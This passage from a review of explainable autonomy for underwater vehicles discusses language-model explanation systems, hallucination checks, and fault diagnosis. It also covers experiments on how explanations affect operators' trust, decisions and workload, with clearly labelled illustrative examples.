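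Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, describe a robot that helps a person inspect the cases of computer drives. Their system uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. It compares two runs of the task and lists the differences, such as which took longer and whether that was typical, and the language model only shortens and rewords this list. The reworded versions were shorter and easier to read, and an automatic score showed that they stayed close in meaning to the originals. Such a score may not be enough for an AUV, because it could miss a one-word change that reverses the meaning, such as "shallower" to "deeper".

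A language model can also run experiments before it answers. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for self-driving cars in which the model sends a simulator requests such as "remove vehicle 1" or "make vehicle 1 turn at time 40". The model uses the results to write its explanation, over several rounds if necessary. Across ten driving scenarios, the method raised the rated correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models tested, but the rater was also a language model.

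### Training a model on simulated missions

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the vehicle's current state and a question, and the model chose both the content and the wording of the answer.

The data came from MOOS-IvP simulations of three scenarios, each in four configurations. In the first, a surface vehicle surveys among obstacles. In the second, an AUV circles waypoints until it receives a survey task. In the third, two vehicles patrol an area without colliding. The researchers recorded the states that affect which behaviour the software selects. For the AUV, these include its depth, whether it has received a GPS update and whether it is making a periodic ascent. This explainer therefore has data about ascents, which the 2023 surrogate lacked.

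GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote questions and answers for the recorded states, guided by a few examples and 48 instructions. For what-if and why-not questions, it also received the changed state or behaviour that the question was about. The result was a dataset of 8,051 instances:

| Type | Number | Example question | Example answer, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1,151 | Why has Gilda activated this behaviour? | It is circling towards point 6, and nothing nearby requires a change |
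| Counterfactual | 3,450 | What if Henry stops being deployed? | It would slow down and eventually stay idle |
| Contrastive | 3,450 | Why is Alpha surveying instead of returning? | It must first finish its objective or receive a command |

These answers are plausible, but Gavriilidis and colleagues do not report checking them against the rules in MOOS-IvP or rerunning any mission to see whether, for example, Henry would slow down and stay idle. A model trained on this dataset learns to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, including any mistakes.

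The researchers fine-tuned three language models, which means that they trained existing models further on the new data. Each had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested the models on 100 instances of each type, before and after this training:

| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Semantic accuracy | Semantic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0.26 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.50 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.82 → 0.88 |
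| Mistral | 0.37 → 0.65 | 0.19 → 0.52 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Falcon | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.90 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with GPT-3.5's answer. These scores improved greatly for Llama2 and Mistral, mainly because the models stopped padding their answers. The two semantic scores check whether the places, states and behaviours in an answer match the vehicle's data:

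precision = matching mentions / all mentions

accuracy = (matching mentions + all other words) / all words

Accuracy counts ordinary words such as "the" as correct, so it is high almost regardless of the content. A causal answer in the dataset has about 42 words, of which between eight and nine are spatial terms. Accuracy would still be 80% if all of those terms were wrong, so precision is more informative.

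Mistral did best overall, so the researchers also trained it on each type of explanation separately and on a balanced mixture:

| Training data | Semantic precision | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.902 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.887 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Causal | 0.884 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual | 0.857 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

An operator would need a model trained on all three types. That model matched GPT-3.5's wording much less closely but was about as precise.

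A precision of 0.884 means that about one mention in nine did not match the vehicle's data, or roughly one per causal answer. Some mismatches are harmless, especially in what-if answers, which have to mention things that have not happened. But neither semantic score can detect a wrong reason. "It turned to avoid the obstacle" would get a perfect score whenever the data included an obstacle, even if something else had made the vehicle turn.

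### What people understood and preferred

Gavriilidis and colleagues ran two user studies with 21 people from the robotics industry and universities, 18 of whom were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles. In the first, participants watched videos of simulated missions with each style of explanation. They answered multiple-choice questions, each with three options, about what was happening. The paper gives the results as percentages, which fit these counts:

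| Questions about | Causal | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state | 15 of 22 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Positions and surroundings | 7 of 15 (47%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Reasons for decisions | 26 of 26 (100%) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| All questions | 48 of 63 (76%) | 44 of 63 (70%) | 37 of 62 (60%) |

Causal explanations ranked first, but only four answers ahead of contrastive ones. The mix of questions also differed between explanation styles. If the three kinds of question were weighted equally, the scores would be 72% for causal, 64% for contrastive and 62% for counterfactual explanations.

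The interface also differed, as causal explanations appeared as captions, whereas participants had to select questions to see the other two styles. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that captions left people too little time to take in spatial details, so the low score for positions may be due more to the captions than to the causal explanations. Causal explanations state the reason for a decision directly, which helps explain the perfect score for decisions.

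All three overall scores were well above the 33% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes from this that the explanations helped. But participants could also see the video, and no group watched it without explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations added.

In the second study, participants saw a map, a description of events and a question, and chose the explanation that best conveyed the robot's state. In each of the three scenarios, they chose among two explanations from experts' templates and one from a language model, without being told which was which. Participants chose a template explanation 70% of the time and the model's 15% of the time. They liked both kinds equally in 13% of cases and liked none in 2%.

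The researchers acknowledge that offering two templates for every model answer exaggerates the gap. The percentages correspond to 60 choices, and in 51 of them people picked either a template or the model's answer. Choosing at random, they would have picked the model's answer about 17 times, but they picked it nine times. People therefore probably preferred the templates, which were written by experts and contained only essential information. The researchers asked about clarity and informativeness, so the study does not show which kind of explanation people understood better.

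The 2025 thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* combines this work with the surrogate model and more clearly separates finding the content of an explanation from communicating it. Domain knowledge, the vehicle's state and surrogate models supply the content, and templates or language models communicate it. According to the abstract, language models also approximate the autonomy software with satisfactory results. A language model used this way needs the same tests as any other surrogate. The abstract also says the work identifies the styles that "most significantly" improve situation awareness, a stronger claim than the 2024 counts support.

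### Catching an invented cause

A hallucination is a detail in a language model's answer that its data do not support. Suppose that an AUV's log contains these invented entries:

| Entry | Time | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | 10:02:50 | Distance from survey line | 6 m |
| 312 | 10:03:10 | Behaviour | Changed from survey to GPS fix |
| 313 | 10:03:10 | Trigger | 30 minutes since last fix |
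| 314 | 10:03:40 | Depth | 24 m, decreasing |

A vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix because a timer ran out. When the operator asks why, a language model answers, "The vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix because a strong current pushed it off its survey line." The answer is fluent, names the right behaviour and fits the six-metre error, but the log contains no record of a current. An operator who believed the answer might unnecessarily move the rest of the survey to calmer water.

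Developers can expose the error by requiring the model to list its claims, each with a supporting log entry, before it writes the sentence. Ordinary software then checks that each entry exists and that its field and value match the claim. The model must cite a trigger for any claim about the cause of a behaviour.

| Claim | Entry cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is climbing | 314 | Accepted |
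| It is going to get a GPS fix | 312 | Accepted |
| It was off its survey line | 311 | Accepted |
| A strong current pushed it off | 311 | Rejected, because the entry records a distance and no current |
| This made it climb | 311 | Rejected, because the entry is not a trigger |

The software can then discard the answer and fill in a template from entry 313: "The vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix because 30 minutes have passed since its last one."

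Checking only that each entry exists would not have been enough, because entry 311 is real. The rule about triggers matters most, since it also prevents the model from joining two true facts with an unsupported "because". If the log records no trigger, the model has to answer that the cause is unknown.

The check cannot reveal a cause that is missing from the log or, during a mission, from the messages that have reached shore.

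### Grounding several models in an ontology

Ellis and colleagues present the most complete architecture for underwater operations, which combines an ontology with several language models. One model identifies the type of mission from the operator's description, a second checks whether the vehicle can perform it, a third writes a plan, and a fourth executes the plan. A fifth works with the operator to diagnose faults.

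The ontology supplies each model with the facts it needs. For example, one of its rules is that a vehicle can plan a path if it can work out its own position and has a path-planning program. The model that judges feasibility can then compare the list of capabilities the mission requires with the list of those the vehicle has, and doesn't need to reason about individual pieces of equipment.

The researchers tested three models in simulation on a mission to map a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. They used three versions of a vehicle, which could do all, part or none of the mission. Each model judged each version five times with the mission's requirements from the ontology and five times without them:

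| Correct judgements, with → without requirements | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mission possible | 60% → 100% | 20% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| Part of it possible | 80% → 40% | 20% → 0% | 100% → 40% |
| None of it possible | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Ellis and colleagues conclude that the results validate the ontology. It clearly helped when only part of the mission was possible, because without the requirements it supplied, the models tended to answer that a vehicle with no manipulator arm could do everything. But it made Llama3 and Qwen2.5 worse when the whole mission was possible. Over all 15 judgements, the requirements improved only GPT-OSS, which rose from 12 correct to 15, while Llama3 stayed at 12 and Qwen2.5 fell from 8 to 7.

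The other roles gave mixed results:

| Task | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the mission types | 87% | 100% | 87% |
| Wrote a plan that would complete a simple inspection | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrote a plan that would complete the inspection and anode tests | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average corrections needed from a person while carrying out the inspection | Could not run it reliably | 3.4 | 0 |

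GPT-OSS sometimes interpreted the description to mean that the vehicle had to find the anodes but not test them. The wording, "identify anodes which can then be tested", allows that reading, so a good interface would prompt the operator to confirm. The simulated mission had no faults, and the researchers did not test the diagnostic role or ask the system to explain a decision.

*Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* (Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for two simulated AUVs. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, lists each vehicle's sensors and possible actions. A language model uses these facts to build behaviour trees, and a person can identify objects that the vehicles do not recognise. All missions passed validation. When the researchers removed the structured knowledge, the model became prone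 to hallucinations.

### Diagnosing faults with the operator

The underwater system closest to a conversation about causes is AURA, which Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*. It runs a simulation of the vehicle alongside the real one, gives both the same commands, and looks for unusual differences between them:

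D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the vehicle's measured state, *μ* is the expected state, and *Σ* describes how much the measurements normally vary and how they vary together. For a single measurement, *D* is how many standard deviations it is from its expected value. In one of the paper's examples, the heading should be 2° but is 35°. If headings normally vary with a standard deviation of 5° (an invented figure), *D* is 6.6, which is far too large to be ordinary noise.

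A small language model then describes the difference in words. A larger model searches manuals and engineering forums, proposes causes, and discusses them with the operator, who can add information and reject suggestions. AURA cannot control the vehicle. Once the operator confirms a cause, AURA stores the case and retrieves it when something similar happens.

Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA on a small ROV in a tank by pushing or obstructing it. Reaching a diagnosis took an average of 1.8 turns of conversation with five stored cases and 6.2 with none. An expert rated the specificity of the first description 4.8 out of 5 with the stored cases and 2.7 without them.

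These results are less impressive than they look. The new faults belonged to the same classes as the stored ones. The third level of the rating scale required using past cases, so a system with an empty database could not reach it. Each conversation ended when the operator was over 90% confident in the agreed cause, so a shorter conversation shows faster agreement but not necessarily a more accurate diagnosis. An operator who reads "consistent with previously validated instances of magnetic interference" may also agree too readily when the real cause is new.

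### Diagnosing faults without the operator

A vehicle under ice may have nobody to consult. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, tested whether a language model could take over when the vehicle detects an unexpected problem. In their simulated fault, a mass inside the AUV slides forward and pushes the nose down. The elevator, a movable fin that controls pitch, can counteract only a limited shift:

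authority ratio = actual shift / largest shift the elevator can counteract

The vehicle can continue if the ratio is below 1, but has to abort by dropping a weight and floating to the surface if it is above 1. A shift of 5 mm gives a ratio of 0.21 at cruising speed. A shift of 50 mm gives 2.08 at cruising speed and 1.25 during the faster descent.

The researchers ran 480 trials with one frontier model, gpt-5.5, and three smaller models that can run locally. Every prompt contained the telemetry, but the amount of engineering guidance varied. A diagnosis counted as correct if the model listed the mass shift among its top three causes.

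| Model | Correct diagnosis with full / reduced / minimal guidance | Continued after small shift, cruise / descent | Aborted after large shift, cruise / descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 85% / 90% / 85% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 78% / 68% / 60% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| gemma4:12b | 42% / 30% / 38% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 10% / 28% / 25% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |

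The choice of model mattered much more than the guidance, whose effect on the top-three score was too small to distinguish from chance. However, guidance may have helped gpt-5.5 rank the causes. The model put the mass shift first in 75% of trials with full guidance and 43% with minimal guidance.

A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a correct decision. Nemotron, the best local model at diagnosis, almost always aborted after the harmless shift. Gemma aborted in every trial, so half its decisions were right even though it could not tell the two cases apart. The frontier model usually continued after a large shift during descent, when the vehicle was already nose-down and the fault was harder to see.

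The weaker models often attributed the dive to a broken elevator, even though the telemetry showed the elevator following its commands. Gpt-oss did more calculations than the others, but often only after settling on this explanation. Software could catch this kind of error by comparing the commanded and measured angles in the log, and reject the diagnosis before anyone acted on it. Halba and colleagues recommend that the vehicle's ordinary software calculate such indicators, including how much control the elevator has left.

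Running a model on board also uses power. Halba and colleagues note that even a small one, on purpose-built hardware, can more than double the idle power of a low-power vehicle such as the Tethys long-range AUV. They did not measure this in their trials, which ran the models on a desktop graphics card. The median time per answer was about 45 to 250 seconds, depending on the model. Doubling the idle power for 250 seconds uses about as much extra energy as four minutes of idling, which is acceptable after a rare fault. Keeping a model running throughout a long mission in case the operator has a question would be much harder to justify.

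### Keeping language models out of the control loop

Celi and colleagues argue that language models currently belong in a layer that supports the operator. Existing software would still steer the vehicle, estimate its position, manage communications and carry out the mission. A language model could summarise the telemetry, reconstruct the order of events, suggest causes of a fault and compare possible changes of plan. Any action that affects the vehicle would still have to pass through the autonomy software and its safety checks. They also suggest that a model on board could help select the most useful information to send over a slow link.

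They base their argument on field experience and the known weaknesses of language models, especially in reasoning about causes and time, and report no experiments. The fault-recovery trials support part of the argument. The simulator checked each model-written mission file before running it, yet many of the files continued a mission that should have ended. Existing checks can block invalid commands but can miss bad decisions expressed as valid commands.

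A language model that cannot control the vehicle can still mislead an operator into aborting a healthy mission or continuing a failing one, so the evidence for each of its explanations needs checking.

The underwater and maritime systems differ in how much they would help an operator with a question:

| System | Does it answer the operator's questions? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gavriilidis and colleagues | Yes: why, why-not and what-if | Simulated missions and 21 participants |
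| Buchholz and colleagues | Yes, about the cause of a fault | An ROV in a tank |
| Ellis and colleagues | Not tested; it judges feasibility, plans and carries out missions | Simulation |
| Grimaldi and colleagues | No; it plans missions | Simulation |
| Halba and colleagues | No; it diagnoses faults and plans the response | Simulation |

### Flexible wording or repeatable answers

Gavriilidis and colleagues argue that templates take a long time to write and do not scale to complex or changing missions. The criticism is fair, since someone must write a new sentence for every new behaviour. But their method also needed instructions for each scenario, and adding a behaviour would require new training data. A general model that receives facts in its prompt avoids this retraining, although developers still have to make those facts available.

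The main advantage of templates is that they always give the same answer for the same data, whereas language models can give different ones. When Llama3 judged the same fully capable vehicle five times against the same mission, it was right three times and wrong twice. A template based on a faulty rule would have been wrong all five times, which makes the fault easier to find before launch. Developers testing a language model have to run each case many times, and a rare error may still appear only at sea. Variation in wording alone is less serious, although MIRIAM's customers wanted standard sentences.

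During a mission, it is probably safest to have a language model interpret the question, software find the reason, and a template word the answer. The operator can then ask in any words and still get a predictably worded answer. Flexible wording is more useful after the vehicle is recovered, when the full log is available, a summary has to connect many events, and the reader has time to check each claim against its log entry.

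## Effects on operators' trust, decisions and workload

An operator can get an accurate, well-worded answer and still make the wrong decision. Most of the studies described so far did not record whether participants correctly continued or aborted a mission. Instead, Robb and colleagues scored the awareness of 16 people, the 21-person study of explanation length collected ratings, and the 238-person study and one of the 2024 user studies tested whether people could work out what had happened. The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments with other uncrewed vehicles.

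Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | Usual measure | AUV example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A questionnaire | The operator rates the vehicle as dependable |
| Understanding | Questions with known answers | The operator identifies a climb as a GPS fix |
| Reliance | Good choices accepted and bad ones rejected | The operator lets a healthy vehicle continue and aborts when one is failing |
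| Mission performance | Time, fuel or work completed | The vehicle finishes the survey and comes back |

Better understanding does not guarantee a better decision, or a better decision a better mission outcome. An operator may fully understand why the vehicle climbed and still abort the mission, or may make a bad decision and still recover a complete survey because the fault turned out to be mild.

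### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose that operators judge 100 changes of plan by an AUV, of which 70 are sound and 30 result from faults. All these numbers are invented:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Sound changes accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Faulty changes rejected, out of 30 | 21 | 10 |
| All changes accepted, out of 100 | 65 | 83 |
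| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 77 | 73 |

With this explanation, needless aborts fall from 14 to 7, but missed faults rise from 9 to 20. If a missed fault counts as 20 units of loss and a needless abort as one, the total loss more than doubles, from 194 to 407 units. Measuring only trust or acceptance would make the explanation look like a success.

Researchers often separate the ability to tell good choices from bad ones from a general tendency to agree. If *H* is the share of good choices a person accepts and *F* the share of bad ones, then:

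sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

*z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting. In the example, the explanation lowers sensitivity from 1.37 to 0.85 and moves bias from −0.16 to −0.86.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment led by Adella Bhaskara in which people who saw more of a decision aid's reasoning rejected its bad advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

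### Accepting or rejecting a recommended plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment with the most encouraging result. Participants acted as an operator in charge of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and recommended one of them. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation, and in three of each eight the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

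Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The last column combines them, using the agent's success rate of five in eight:

| What the agent showed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
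| The plans and its reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plans, its reasons and its uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. The agent's reasons helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, while statements of uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad advice. One such statement was that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. People can check a specific doubt like this, so for an AUV, "There is no recent thruster report" might be more useful than "medium confidence".

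The fuller explanations did not increase workload or response time. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest explanation than with the plans alone, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate. The experiment therefore could not show how people respond to a false explanation.

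### Experiments in Western Australia

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments with a similar task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 short missions. A map showed a search area and two aerial, ground or surface vehicles. Participants had up to 25 seconds to choose the better vehicle based on travel time, fuel consumption, how easily others could detect it, and conditions such as rain along its route. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

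The aid showed how much weight it gave to each factor in every mission, and in half of them it also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the calculation left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the aid's graph, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

The next table gives the effects of the fuller explanation as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. About half the participants also saw a label showing the aid's confidence level.

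| Measure | Without confidence labels | With confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting good advice | 0.70 higher | 0.57 higher |
| Rejecting bad advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Telling good advice from bad | 0.39 better | 0.32 better |
| Leaning towards agreement | 0.63 stronger | 0.45 stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | 0.42 shorter | No significant difference |
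| Workload | 0.16 lower | 0.20 lower |
| Trust | 0.34 higher | No significant difference |

Most of the additional advice people accepted was good, so their stronger tendency to agree was not harmful in itself. But the explanations did not help them reject bad advice, even though the mistakes were visible on the screen. Rejecting bad advice is what AUV operators most need help with.

The confidence labels are relevant to MIRIAM, which uses similar ones. Participants learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. They accepted less of the aid's advice when it was labelled "somewhat confident", so they caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy.

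One likely reason is that the best decision was the same under both labels. Someone with no other information should accept advice whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and the labels made pilots less likely to follow bad advice.

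A confidence label helps if it shows the operator whether the chance of a fault is above or below the threshold for aborting. MIRIAM's "high confidence" label covers everything above 80%, so if a fault is the main alternative to the stated reason, the chance of a fault could be anywhere from near zero to almost 20%. If the operator should abort at 5%, the label doesn't show whether to abort or continue.

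### Explanations shown throughout or on request

MIRIAM explains a decision when the operator asks, while the aids in these experiments always displayed their reasons. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, expecting people to pay more attention to information they had chosen to see.

In two experiments, with 73 and 88 undergraduates, each person completed 50 missions with the brief explanation, 50 with the full one and 50 with a choice between them. The aid was right 80% of the time. Having a choice did not make people more accurate than always seeing the brief or the full version. In the first experiment, people also rated their workload higher when they had a choice, perhaps because choosing took effort. In the second, which measured workload after every mission, workload did not differ significantly.

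People asked for the full explanation on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never asked for it. In the first experiment, people asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

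An AUV operator may similarly fail to ask about a climb that looks routine but results from a fault, which is another argument for having the vehicle send its reason automatically. People asked more often in an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, requesting more information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, with similar accuracy.

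The 2025 experiments also produced weaker results for full explanations than the team's earlier work. In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of good advice with the full explanation and 88% with the brief one. There was no significant overall difference between the three conditions in how well people told good advice from bad in either experiment. When the researchers combined all six of their experiments with this task, full explanations did improve that ability. Full explanations also sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust, but did not help people reject bad advice.

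A four-point improvement in accepting good advice may not be enough to make an explanation worthwhile. Suppose that 5 of every 100 climbs signal a fault and that missing a fault is again 20 times as bad as a needless abort. Accepting four percentage points more of the 95 healthy climbs prevents 3.8 needless aborts. That benefit is cancelled if the share of faults the operator catches falls by 3.8 percentage points, or 0.19 faults. Each participant in the first experiment saw only about ten wrong recommendations per condition, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a fall of that size.

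### When additional information made decisions worse

Bhaskara's review describes two studies by Wright and colleagues in which adding information to a simple reason removed some of the reason's benefit. In one, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent sometimes recommended changing the route, giving either no reason, a reason such as dense fog in the area, or the reason and the time of the report.

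People accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave only the reason than when it gave no reason. Most or all of this improvement disappeared when the agent added the time of the report. Yet people trusted the reason-only version least and rated it the hardest to use, so choosing a design by its trust rating would have ruled out the version that best protected people from bad advice.

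This is awkward for AUV interfaces, because an operator with late data needs to know how old a report is. The problem may be that the operator has to work out what the report's age implies. Someone told that a fog report is an hour old, for example, still has to decide whether the fog has cleared. An AUV explainer could add the implication: "This depth reading is 12 minutes old. The vehicle could have surfaced since then." Researchers would need to test whether that wording avoids the problem.

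In their other study, Wright and colleagues measured mission performance by the resources a simulated team of soldiers used on its way to a destination. In an experiment that added a robot to the team, participants used the most fuel when the interface showed only the routes, and the least when it also gave the reasons for a suggestion. Fuel use rose again when the interface added predictions of future resource use. Battery use did not differ between versions of the interface. In an earlier experiment without the robot, there was no difference in the use of any resource.

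Additional information can also slow people down. In the experiment with the robot, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had reasons or predictions to read. The convoy study found no such delay. Neither it nor the study by Mercado and colleagues found an increase in workload.

In another study in the review, Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to test people's awareness of a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. People were better at understanding the robot's reasoning and projecting what would happen when the display included predicted outcomes as well as reasons. When the display also included uncertainty, their scores were not significantly better than with the simpler displays. Showing uncertainty had helped people reject bad advice in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, so its effect probably depends on how an interface presents it and whether people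 can act on it.

### When a robot leaves the planned route

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles an AUV's change of plan. Eighty-two people, with an average age of 24, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to meet a supply helicopter. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. On the next mission, it left the planned route.

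For half the participants, the robot gave regular spoken updates and explained that the river had dried up, which opened a faster route. For the others, it turned without saying anything. The researchers also varied the outcome. In half the cases the team arrived two minutes early, and in the rest the riverbed contained quicksand and the mission failed.

On a seven-point scale, trust immediately after the turn was 1.2 points higher among people who had heard the explanation. The difference was still 0.8 points after participants learned the outcome. Hearing the explanation did not increase workload. The silent robot also gave no other updates, so the difference in trust may not be due to the explanation alone. However, the updates had no significant effect on trust during training, when the robot kept to the plan, so the explanation for the turn probably mattered more.

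An AUV operator who gets a reason for a detour may likewise be less alarmed by it. But the robot's reason was wrong for the participants who met the quicksand, and the explanation had raised their trust before they found out. After the outcome, trust in a robot that had explained its turn and failed did not differ significantly from trust in a silent robot that had succeeded. With about 20 people per group, this does not show that the two were equal, but it is a reason not to assume that stable trust is calibrated. Participants could not overrule the robot, so the study did not measure reliance.

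### Trust after anomalies and errors

In a 2017 study involving an AUV, Hastie and colleagues examined trust triggers, which are events that change how much a person trusts the vehicle, such as an anomalous sensor reading. Several triggers noticeably changed participants' trust, and the researchers judged the changes appropriate. Participants also had a clearer mental model with the combined interface than with text alone.

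A loss of trust after a strange sensor reading is a good sign, but a stricter test would give operators similar readings with different causes. If their trust fell as much after a harmless glitch as after a serious fault, they would be reacting to the strange reading without judging what it meant.

In *Transparency in HRI*, Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021) studied a hospital robot that assessed people with suspected Covid-19. The effect of the robot's errors on trust depended on how transparent the interaction was. With high transparency, participants also made better-informed decisions about their health. This suggests that an explanation can be useful even when the robot makes mistakes. An AUV operator's decision, however, depends on the condition of a machine rather than on advice about the operator's own body.

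Operators may see the same vehicle fail many times over several years, and experiments with a single mission do not show how this affects their trust. The thesis *Building and breaking trust* (Nesset, 2025) includes two studies of repeated failures and attempts to repair trust, and compares ways of measuring trust. These studies concern human-robot interaction in general, not the supervision of an AUV.

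### From short simulations to long AUV missions

In the experiments that measured acceptance and rejection, participants were playing the role of operators, and none of the vehicles was underwater. Each study differs from AUV supervision in other ways too:

| Study | How people received explanations | Important difference from AUV supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | On screen throughout | The supporting information was always accurate |
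| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | On screen throughout | People learned after each mission whether the advice had been right |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | On screen throughout or on request | All the data were current, and each decision took 30 seconds at most |
| Kox and colleagues | Spoken by the robot without being asked | People travelled with the robot and could not overrule it |
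| Hastie and colleagues | In text, with or without graphics | The vehicle was an AUV, but the study measured trust, not decisions |
| Nesset and colleagues | While interacting with the robot | The decisions concerned people's own health |

The finding that full explanations help people accept good advice is probably the one that applies best to AUV operators. The benefit could be larger for them, because the students in the experiments had just completed 20 practice missions and knew the task well, while an AUV's behaviour may be new to its operator.

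Rejecting bad choices is likely to be harder at sea. The students could compare the aid's calculation with a map that showed every relevant condition. An AUV operator may have only an incomplete set of messages from the vehicle itself. A faulty sensor can also corrupt both the decision and the explanation. More detail about the reasoning won't help an operator who has no independent information to check it against.

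Whether explanations help operators also depends on how reliable the vehicle usually is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2023 experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants, before each set of missions, how reliable the aid was. Fuller explanations helped people reject bad advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, possibly because they then checked the explanations less carefully. An AUV that has completed many missions without trouble is closer to the highly reliable aid. In the experiments by Mercado and colleagues and the Western Australian team, by contrast, between 20% and 38% of recommendations were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

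Operators may also get too little practice to benefit from full explanations. In the second 2025 experiment, full explanations made no significant difference in the first block of 50 missions. In the third, where participants received feedback after each mission, those with full explanations were better than those with brief ones at telling good advice from bad (*d* = 0.60). An AUV operator may make only a few such decisions in a day and may not learn whether they were right until someone has analysed the recovered vehicle's log. Replaying old missions in a simulator would give operators faster feedback.

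The results for workload and speed are the least useful for AUVs. Saving a few seconds matters little when status reports arrive a minute apart, and a workload rating for a half-minute task does not show how demanding a shift of several hours is. The difficulty on a long mission may be staying attentive while nothing happens and then remembering what the vehicle was supposed to do. An experiment could test this by having operators supervise a mission for several hours, with some messages delayed or dropped and a fault introduced late in the mission. A short explanation that restates the objective might help much more there than in a half-minute task.

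### How many operators a test needs

Using real AUV operators would solve some of these problems, but few are available. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here *d* is the effect size the researchers want to detect. The value of *z₁* is 1.96 for a two-tailed test at the usual 5% significance threshold, and *z₂* is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a medium effect of 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. The exact calculation for a *t*-test gives 64 per group, or 128 in total.

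Smaller groups can reliably detect only very large effects:

| People in each group | Chance of detecting a medium effect | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.5 |

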